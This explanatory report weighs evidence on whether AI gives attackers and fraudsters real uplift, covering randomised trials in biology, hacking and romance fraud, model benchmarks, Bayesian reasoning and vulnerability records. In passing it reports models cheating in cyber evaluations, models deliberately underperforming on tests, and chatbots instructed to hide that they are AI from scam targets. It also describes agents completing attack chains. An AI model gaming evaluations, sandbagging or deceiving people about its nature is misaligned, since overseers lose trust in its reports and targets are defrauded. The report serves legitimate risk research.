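# Public Indicators That Could Settle Whether AI Gives Real Help to Attackers and Fraudsters

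## What the dispute is about and what an indicator must do

People who study AI misuse use "uplift" to mean the extra success, speed or scale that a wrongdoer gains from using AI rather than other tools. Whether uplift is real, and how large it is, has become a central dispute in AI policy. The answer affects how freely companies should release powerful models and how much everyone else should spend on defence. The dispute is mainly about cyberattacks, biological attacks and fraud.

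Plenty of public evidence has not settled the dispute. In September 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, published a long account of how spies and criminals had used Claude. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, drew two findings from it. None of the intrusions relied on a novel technique, yet operators completed breaches in two to three hours. Sceptics can accurately cite the first finding to support their view, and believers can do the same with the second.

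To make progress, the two sides need an indicator, meaning a quantity or event that outsiders can observe and that should differ depending on whether uplift is real. Before choosing one, they have to agree on which things to compare.

### Uplift as a comparison

A claim about uplift has two halves, namely what a person manages with AI and what the same person would have managed without it. The second half is the baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set it at what open documents, search engines and ordinary software already allow, and they express the comparison as a ratio:

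U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means AI adds nothing, and a value of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign in itself, because AI has made someone capable of a harm they could not cause before.

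The ratio is simple, but it can mislead because it doesn't show the baseline success rate. A rise from one success in a million attempts to five in a million gives U = 5, and so does a rise from 10% to 50%. Anyone who quotes the ratio should also quote the baseline.

The baseline is hard to establish. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI. That choice is sensible in principle, but such attackers become harder to find as AI spreads into everyday software. People often use the level measured before some date instead, which means the comparison also includes everything else that changed after that date.

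The companies also disagree about how much uplift is cause for concern. Vaccaro and colleagues collected their wordings. OpenAI commits to watching for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, Anthropic for models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction, and Google for assistance with high-impact cyberattacks. The companies test for these things with different tasks and scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's framework for setting its danger line at "material uplift" without giving a number for "material". Under that rule, two people could disagree about whether the same test result crossed the line.

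### Four claims under one word

Much of the quarrel comes from running together four claims that need different evidence.

The claim that AI helps attackers and fraudsters can mean four things, each of which can be true while the next is false. The weakest is that a model can do a harmful task, or a large part of one. The second is that wrongdoers use models for such tasks. The third is that wrongdoers succeed more often, faster or on a larger scale because of the model, which is uplift in the strict sense. The fourth is that total harm rises after defenders have also used AI and changed what they do.

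In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) address part of this problem. They ask whether a system can serve a malicious purpose at all, how well it serves that purpose, and whether people use it that way in practice. Probing a model before release can show whether it can do the task even once. Measuring how well it does the task takes experiments, including comparisons with other methods. Observing actual use requires catching wrongdoers in the act, and Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects because wrongdoers try to stay hidden.

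There is now abundant evidence that attackers and fraudsters use AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This count is enough to establish that many people tried, but not how many of them would have done just as well with a search engine and an older hacking tool.

The step from success to total harm causes the most confusion, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 attempted break-ins at a group of companies used to produce 10 successes. The companies then use AI to find and fix their weak points, so attackers with the old tools would now succeed only 4 times. The attackers adopt AI too and get back to 10. Their uplift ratio, compared with the same attackers without AI, is 2.5, which is large, but the number of successful break-ins is unchanged. Crime figures can therefore stay flat despite strong uplift, or rise without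 any, for instance if more people have turned to crime.

Two attempts at formal risk modelling keep these quantities separate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* splits uplift into a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and access to richer and better defended victims. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the probability of success separately from the damage per successful attack. The split matters when choosing an indicator, because a criminal who uses AI to send ten times as many fraudulent emails at the old success rate has gained a great deal, and a study of success per email would not detect that gain.

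A separate dispute, set aside here, is about AI acting without a malicious user. In 2026, several developers' models broke into real systems during security tests without a criminal directing them. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the argument that followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, answered that this was "not a credible warning", since Amodei had not explained how such a network would spread, persist or escape the police. The break-ins bear on only the weakest of the four claims about uplift, that models can do the task.

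### Who holds which position

Anthropic is the clearest proponent of the view that uplift is large and already visible. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the account that Riley summarised, the company writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed teams and individuals. Its best argument is that AI can help attackers evade detection. Defenders used to force attackers to write new malicious software by learning to recognise the old. One Russian-speaking espionage operator had AI agents check whether security products detected his tools, then modify and rebuild them until the products did not. If this works widely, an old and important form of defence becomes much weaker, though Anthropic qualifies this point with "at least in theory".

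In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further and calls the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable". His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. This is evidence of what a model can do, but in the misuse cases Anthropic later published, the cyber operators used the company's less powerful models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos.

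Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has given reasons to expect AI to help attackers more than defenders, reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Automated tools do well when the signal of success is unambiguous, as it is for an attacker whose break-in either works or fails. Defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect, so a human has to weigh each defensive step. This is a good argument about where things are heading, but Martin also notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

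The opposing camp accepts that AI is powerful but thinks defenders get most of the benefit. The best-known statement of this view is Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in a single release. It argues that attackers have the advantage when finding a flaw takes months of expert labour, because they need only one flaw while defenders must find them all. If finding flaws takes much less labour, it argues, defenders can look everywhere, and the finite supply of flaws will eventually run out. Mozilla adds in a footnote that if AI writes ever more of the code, software may outgrow human understanding and flaws may multiply as fast as anyone can find them.

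The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla, provided that software makers can write the patches and get them to users quickly. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, points out that people raised the same fear about Metasploit, a toolkit for running known attacks, and about fuzzing, which feeds a program random input until it breaks. He says defenders came out ahead each time.

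Schneier's condition matters a lot. Firefox has a skilled security team and reaches its users with regular updates. The intrusions that Anthropic described relied heavily on stolen passwords and unpatched network equipment, and even a perfect browser would not fix either problem. So Mozilla and Anthropic may both be right, Mozilla about Firefox and Anthropic about a mid-sized company with an old router.

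Experts tend to expect the balance between attackers and defenders to change over time. The US National Academies' rapid review, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term, but finds that defence could become stronger later with sustained investment. In an expert survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, more than eight in ten respondents thought AI very likely to improve every defensive capability they were asked about, and 57% thought it was helping attackers more in the near term.

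Others say that nobody has shown much uplift at all. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, called the promise of better, faster and stronger attackers "marketing nonsense" at a Dublin conference in November 2026. She described a group specialising in business email fraud, in which criminals impersonate a trusted organisation to extract money, whose messages got worse after it took up AI. The text did not match the subject line or the attachment, and sometimes there was no text. In another case, attackers had language models write code to exploit a chain of browser flaws, but the code often didn't work as intended and was noisy enough for defenders to spot easily.

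Larson and Anthropic disagree less than it seems. She grants that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, and Anthropic's cases contain no novel technique. The definition of uplift used here includes speed and scale, so Larson has conceded some uplift. They still disagree about whether more and faster attempts lead to more victims, and neither has a sample that could show this. Anthropic states that it picked the most notable cases and that they are not typical. Proofpoint's researchers can recognise AI most easily when it leaves blunders, because a fraudulent email that AI wrote well looks like one that a person wrote well.

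On fraud, the disagreement is about quality versus quantity, and Mozilla's hopeful argument is of limited use because no update can stop people from believing a convincing message. On biology, Amodei forecasts only that risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that found wide disagreement among experts about the size of the threat. The doubters' strongest evidence is a laboratory trial in which AI help made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Both sides can argue over a stream of incidents in cybersecurity, but biological attacks are so rare that an indicator has to detect something earlier than the harm.

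### Tests for an indicator

Four properties decide how much an indicator is worth in this dispute.

Manipulability is how easily an interested party can change the indicator without changing what it is meant to measure. For example, Anthropic uses automated filters and its own investigators to find the accounts it bans, so a stricter filter or a bigger team would raise its count of banned accounts even if misuse stayed level and the company acted in good faith.

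Lag is the time between a change in the world and its appearance in the indicator. Anthropic's September 2026 cases went back as far as December 2025. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that large human-subject studies can take months while models advance from week to week, so a careful result may describe a model that people have stopped using. A leading indicator avoids this delay because it moves before the harm it warns of, but that harm may never follow.

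A confound is something other than AI uplift that moves the indicator in the same way. In October 2026, hackers attacked supermarket refrigeration systems in France. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) describes how the AI critic Gary Marcus listed the attack among signs of a coming storm and said AI agents may have facilitated it. Experts consulted by *Politico* thought the hackers had more likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Exposed devices are a confound because they existed before AI and will lead to alarming incidents with or without it.

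The last property is diagnostic power, meaning how much a result should change a reasonable person's mind. Even an indicator that is reported honestly and promptly is useless if it would look much the same whether or not uplift were real. Diagnostic power can be quantified.

### How far evidence should move two people who disagree

The tool is Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4. A probability of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9. The rule is then:

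new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if uplift is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if uplift is not real. For example, a news report that is 90% likely to appear if uplift is real and 30% likely to appear if it is not has a ratio of 3.

A sceptic who puts the probability of real uplift at 10% would raise it to 25% on that news, because the odds go from 1/9 to 3/9. A believer who starts at 80% would rise to about 92%, because the odds go from 4 to 12. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would shrink only from 70 percentage points to 67, and they would still disagree.

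With a likelihood ratio of 30, the sceptic's odds become 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%, and the believer's become 120 to 1, or about 99%. Both now think uplift is more likely than not, and they could probably agree on a policy.

Several weak pieces of evidence can do nearly the same job as one strong piece if they are independent. Three independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply to 27, which is nearly as good as a single item with a ratio of 30. But twenty news stories about one Anthropic report count as one item, and so do several incidents that are public only because the same company chose to publish them.

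People also disagree about the ratio, which is a worse problem than disagreeing about the starting odds and largely explains why each side reads the same news as support. Suppose the believer gives Anthropic's report a ratio of 3. The sceptic reasons that any company with a team looking for striking cases of misuse will find some every year, so the report was 90% likely with or without uplift and its ratio is 1. The sceptic stays at 10% and the believer climbs to 92%, so they are further apart than before, though neither has made an arithmetic error. The remedy is for both to state the ratio before they know the result, because afterwards each has a motive to choose a convenient one.

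An indicator's value also depends on what we would learn if the event did not happen. Suppose a dramatic event has a 60% chance of happening within a year if uplift is real and a 2% chance if it is not. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 30. If it does not, the ratio is 40/98, or about 0.4, and a believer's confidence falls only from 80% to about 62%. This indicator could persuade a sceptic that uplift is real but could hardly persuade a believer that it is not. A believer who proposes it as the test therefore risks little, and the sceptic should ask for a second indicator that could provide strong evidence against uplift.

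### Measures that become targets

All of this assumes that the indicator will keep tracking the same thing once people start to care about it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s, holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. They find ways to change the number without changing what it is supposed to measure.

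AI safety testing already offers an example. Vaccaro and colleagues describe "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a better safety benchmark score as progress on safety, although the score mostly rises with general ability. They also mention models that deliberately underperform in tests. The pressure on a score would grow if a bet or a regulation depended on it.

Almost everyone who produces evidence about uplift has a stake in what it shows. AI developers have reasons to understate uplift and reasons to overstate it. Goldstein and Sastry observe that employees who believe their company wants to ship a product may have an incentive to play down its risks. But a model that seems dangerous also seems impressive, and Ars Technica, in *Mozilla* (2026), described a debate over whether Anthropic was simply building hype when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also campaigns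 for binding regulation of AI, which its misuse reports help to justify. These interests don't make the reports false, but they do mean that an outsider can learn less from the decision to publish a case than from the case itself.

New dangers help security vendors sell protection. Larson's scepticism is more credible because it goes against that interest, though his company already sells products that stop fraudulent email and loses nothing by telling customers that defence remains the same. Governments have budgets and powers to defend as well as citizens, and the agency that employs Chismon is building an AI defence system for government networks. Commentators who have predicted a catastrophe, or predicted that none would come, would like to have been right.

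Criminals also distort the evidence. Most hide their methods, so the visible record understates their use of AI. Extortionists exaggerate what they can do, because a victim who believes the worst pays sooner. In one of Anthropic's cases, intruders at an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If an incident count accepted such claims without checking them, criminals could inflate it. An indicator is harder to distort when a false signal costs the criminal money, so purchases of a tool are better evidence than boasts about one.

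## Controlled trials and model tests

Much of the evidence in this dispute is public only because someone with a stake in the outcome chose to release it. Controlled trials are less exposed to that problem. Researchers say in advance what they will measure, give AI to some people but not others, and count who succeeds. This measures uplift in the strict sense. Tests of a model working alone cannot measure uplift because they have no comparison group of people, but they are much quicker and cheaper.

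### Why random assignment helps

If researchers randomly choose which hackers get AI, the two groups differ only by chance in skill, motivation and other traits, including those nobody recorded. Without random assignment, the AI users might do better because they are younger, keener or better funded. Chance differences matter less as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how big a gap they could plausibly produce. Both groups also work during the same weeks, so outside events affect them alike.

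Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held a contest that shows how hard it is to measure AI's effect without random assignment. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools, while 958 teams did not. AI seemed to help experienced teams and hold back weaker ones. But the teams presumably chose for themselves whether to use it, and weak teams that use AI may differ in other ways from weak teams that don't.

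Random assignment has limits too. Participants know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try, and the result applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. A study described as an "uplift study" also may not have used random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids such labels because they don't specify a study's design or the direction of the effect.

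### The Active Site trial

The most informative biology trial so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to test whether AI would help them with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

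An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, and then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them laboratory technique. They were given a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included things they didn't need, and had to work out the rest themselves.

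Before the work began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three tasks, and so did four of the 77 people with it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rate for each task:

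| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

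### What the null result rules out

A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, is more informative when the trial has more power. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists.

The trial had low power because so few people succeeded. With five successes in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 people in the AI group (17%) would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant in the test that Hong and colleagues used. But a true success rate of 17% would not have been enough for a reliable result, because luck can lower the count in one group and raise it in the other. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true success rate with AI was about 22% or more, over three times the rate without AI.

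Hong and colleagues' calculation is slightly more favourable. They put the power at 36% if AI doubled the odds of success, which would mean a success rate of about 12%, and at 73% if AI tripled the odds. They had planned for 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it, a difference that would have been much easier to detect. Outside forecasters had also expected higher rates in both groups.

Readers can also apply Bayes' rule to the nine successes. The two groups were almost the same size, so if AI had no effect, each success was about equally likely to come from either, and the chance of exactly four coming from the AI group was about 25%. If AI doubled the success rate, each success had a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four falls to 10%. The likelihood ratio for a doubling, compared with no effect, is therefore about 0.4. Someone who had been 80%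 sure of a doubling should now be about 62% sure. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.16, and 80% falls to 39%.

The trial is therefore good evidence against the view that the models of mid-2025 tripled a novice's chances, but only weak evidence against a doubling. Sceptics who cite it as proof of no uplift overstate the result.

The secondary outcomes suggest a small benefit. In cell culture, the AI group's lead was just short of statistical significance, and it succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the AI group led 80% to 63%, a significant difference. That comparison calls for some caution because the people who dropped out of each group may differ, and because examining several tasks makes it more likely that one will reach significance by chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps aren't independent, because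 anyone who gets far into a task has passed all the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that novices with AI succeeded at a typical task 1.4 times as often as those without it, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. This is probably the best single summary of how that summer's models affected novices' performance in a laboratory.

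### Bad advice or unpractised hands

How far the result applies to later models depends on why the help was so weak. One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through repeated practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If lack of practice was the main obstacle, better models would help only a little.

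The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reconstructed what participants did in the cloning task, where they had to choose materials and a method before any bench work. They found that only 29 people in the AI group tried a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original analysis implied a rate of 21%, which made bench work look like the main barrier, because it counted all 56 people who had requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones.

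They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. This weakens the trial as evidence about current models, though it doesn't show how much current models would help. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, and the others might have failed at the bench even with the right materials.

### Other studies in biology

The first studies of this kind are now out of date. RAND, a US research institute, randomly assigned small teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability and that the models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI's 2024 study gave half of 100 biologists and students access to GPT-4 and found small gains that were not statistically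 significant. Neither study involved laboratory work.

Later studies of written work have often found much more uplift. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus with and without AI. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. Without the baseline success rate, that could mean a rise from 10% to 34%, or from 50% to 82%.

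In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* gives the accuracy rates as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were still wrong. The evidence is weaker than a full randomised trial would provide because ten participants did all the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. This controls for their ability but makes the result depend on ten people. The AI models often did better alone than the novices who used them. Either the novices ignored good advice or they didn't know how to ask for it, and in both cases practice could increase uplift even if the models didn't improve.

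Amazon's study is larger and points the other way on biology. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The study confirmed uplift only for radiological plans, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. But the rule for confirming uplift was strict. The gain had to be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. A real but modest benefit could easily fail this test. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are judgements about hypothetical attacks.

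There is little other laboratory evidence to compare with the Active Site trial. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with about ten people, too few to settle anything. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That seems to contradict the Active Site trial, but the finding is hard to interpret without the success rate of novices who had no AI. In the Active Site trial, 55% of people without AI succeeded at cell culture, though Hong and colleagues had expected most of them to fail.

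### Trials of hacking

Two randomised trials of hacking reached very different results, and the differences between them are instructive.

The British institute commissioned RAND to run the larger trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave half of 157 participants access to leading models. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, and they attempted three chains of tasks, each amounting to a complete attack. AI's effect on completion was mostly insignificant. On the easiest chain, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost everybody failed the two harder chains, with or without AI.

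A task that nearly everyone fails cannot reveal much uplift. It can only rule out help large enough to get people through the whole task. Safeguards also got in the way. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three more attempts. The trial therefore measured what a fairly law-abiding user gets from a commercial chatbot. A criminal with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision, might get more or less help, depending on how good that model is.

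Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, studied penetration testing, in which people try to break into a network with its owner's permission. They paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same test network. The AI was the agent Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused such work.

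Participants with AI did much better this time, averaging 66 points against 27 for those without, and scoring higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 with AI got from the outer part of the network into the internal part, compared with three of the 20 without. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. Yet someone without AI got the highest individual score, and the same AI agent never reached the internal network when running without a human. The people using the agent still contributed a great deal, often by telling it to abandon approaches that weren't working.

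In the second trial, the AI was an agent that could take actions, the participants knew more about hacking, refusals were rarer, and the tasks allowed partial success. Because these all changed at once, nobody can tell from the results which change mattered most. But the results undermine the idea that AI mainly helps beginners, because experienced people may gain more from a tool whose mistakes they can recognise.

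In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated RAND's tasks with Claude Code and newer, publicly available models from early 2026. The agent solved every task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The trial's main finding was already out of date when they published this, four weeks after the trial.

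The new test had no control group, but the earlier trial had already supplied one. People without AI almost never completed the harder chains, and anyone who could install the agent now had a tool that completed them. Results for people working without AI go out of date far more slowly than models do, so a careful trial remains somewhat useful as a baseline. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, makes the same point about the Active Site trial. There had been major disagreement about what people could do without AI, and later trials can now build on a measured figure.

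### Trials and tests of fraud

Fraud should be easier to study, because the outcome is how an ordinary person responds to a message or a conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. To build trust, both partners followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks, and the researchers told the participants the truth at the end. Each participant talked to both partners, so differences in how trusting people are could not bias the comparison.

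This design tests AI as a replacement for a scammer's staff, whereas the biology and hacking trials tested it as an aid. Even if the AI only matched the human partners, it would help a gang operate at a larger scale, because a gang must recruit and pay each human worker but can run as many copies of a model as it can afford. However, the human partners came from a university and took part as one of their ordinary duties. Professional fraudsters might be more persuasive, so the comparison may overstate the AI's relative performance. The researchers also found that safeguards offered little protection. A one-sentence instruction was enough to stop Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o from disclosing that they were AI.

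Trust after a week does not show that a person would transfer money, and ethical rules prevent researchers from testing this with people's real savings. Real losses also depend on whether banks stop payments and whether victims talk to their families.

UK AISI has developed a way to measure how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The institute describes the approach as scalable, which should make it easier to repeat as new models appear. But this kind of test measures the help that models provide, not whether better help earns fraudsters more money.

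### Tests of models without people

The most common cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are harder because they simulate a whole network, and the attacker must chain many steps to reach the goal.

Scores on both have risen fast. In UK AISI's tests, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% in late 2025. The institute also tracks how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete alone. It first estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. By the spring of 2026, two models had completed one of the institute's simulated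 attacks from start to finish.

If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it more than triples in eight months. RAND's hacking trial took more than eight months from first participant to publication. The main advantage of model tests as an indicator is that they avoid most of this delay.

Model tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a score can overstate what a model did honestly. It also found that scores depend on how much computing power a test allows per attempt, so a tester can make a model look weaker by setting a low limit. Models can also deliberately underperform when told to, although as of December 2025 the institute had seen no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously.

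### From test scores to estimates of risk

If an AI's benchmark score rises from 40% to 60%, we can't tell from that alone how many more companies will suffer a break-in. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has tried to estimate such effects with nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model divides an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts then estimate how an AI with a given benchmark score would change each factor in the risk, from the number of attackers to the damage they do. SaferAI also uses language models to simulate experts, which makes the exercise cheaper to repeat.

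Modest help can matter because its effect compounds across the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have worked. The whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the whole attack succeeds 13% of the time, about twice as often.

The Active Site figures show why the words "once the earlier ones have worked" matter. Multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks (55%, 18% and 12%), as if the tasks were independent, gives about 1%. In fact 6.6% of the group completed all three, more than five times that estimate. People who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the others, and nobody could attempt virus production without first managing cell culture.

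The link between score and success is more uncertain and is based on expert opinion. Experts expected the Active Site trial to find much more uplift than it did. A risk model is still useful in an argument, because both sides have to write down their assumptions and can see which ones affect the result most. But people who disagree about uplift will probably put different numbers into the model, so its output cannot settle their disagreement.

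### No defenders and no real attackers

Critics object that the targets in these tests don't respond to attacks, whereas a real company may notice an intruder, lock accounts and call in help. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tasks, and add that AI may be strengthening defenders in ways that a test of offence alone doesn't measure.

In Yu and colleagues' trial, 15 of the 20 participants with AI strayed outside the part of the network they had permission to attack, compared with two of the 20 without. The typical participant with AI made five or six stray actions, but four made around a hundred each. If each stray action had a 2% chance of setting off an alarm, five would expose the intruder about 10% of the time and a hundred would do so about 87% of the time. An attacker who succeeds more often with AI in an unmonitored test could therefore get caught more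 often in a guarded network.

Many real targets are barely guarded, and the intrusions in Anthropic's reports often began with stolen passwords or unpatched equipment, so a passive test network is fairly realistic for such victims. Tests can also understate what attackers would achieve. METR points out that trials measure a model together with its users' skill at using it, and many users are slow to learn. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. A determined criminal has months to practise and can use tools that others have built around the model.

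The participants are a harder problem than the defenders. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report on the Los Alamos pilot, says that a representative sample is probably impossible to obtain. Students paid by the hour differ from terrorists and professional extortionists, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Real attackers' greater motivation could make AI more useful to them, or it could mean that they would have succeeded without it.

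### Choices that can decide the result

Anyone who designs a trial or test can influence its result without falsifying anything. If the tasks are so hard that everyone fails, or so easy that everyone succeeds, the trial will show no uplift. Using an old model or a strict filter lowers the measured uplift, and using an unfiltered model raises it. Amazon was testing its own product, and its demanding rule made a finding of "no uplift" more likely.

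Registering outcomes in advance limits this freedom, because researchers can't switch to more convenient ones later. Active Site registered its main measure, kept its assessors and analysts from knowing who had AI, and published a result that surprised many experts. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. These safeguards make the trial harder to manipulate than any company's internal test, although somebody still had to choose the tasks and the models.

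Delay is harder to fix. METR reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. It regards the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than the money, and proposes a new round of trials every six months. On that schedule, a repeat trial could be a practical resolution criterion, provided both sides agreed beforehand on which model and what size of effect would count.

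Model tests come out quickly but soon become outdated, because once a model solves every task, the test can't measure further progress. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag challenges are close to that point and that useful tests will soon need live defenders. Those tests will cost far more to build, and their results will depend on the defenders' skill, which gives whoever runs the test another way to influence the outcome.

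## Records of exploited software flaws

Both sides use public records of software flaws to judge whether attackers gain from AI outside controlled trials. These records show which flaws attackers have used and roughly when. They cover thousands of cases and grow daily, but they have no comparison group.

Most publicly known flaws have an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public numbered list. Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, so several organisations keep catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), which list flaws with evidence of real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps one, and the security company VulnCheck keeps a larger one.

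If AI helps attackers, they should turn newly announced flaws into attacks faster and exploit more flaws. Security companies have reported both changes, though some of the change comes from how they count.

### Seven dates for one flaw

The history of a flaw can include seven dates: when somebody discovers it, when somebody discloses it to the public, when it enters the CVE list, when the software maker releases a patch (an update that repairs it), when somebody posts exploit code (a program that takes advantage of it), when an attacker uses it against a real victim, and when a KEV catalogue lists it.

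These events can happen in almost any order. A flaw is called a zero-day if the first attack comes before the patch, and an n-day if attacks start only after the patch is out. N-days matter in this dispute because a patch shows what the software maker changed, and AI may help attackers use that change to find the flaw.

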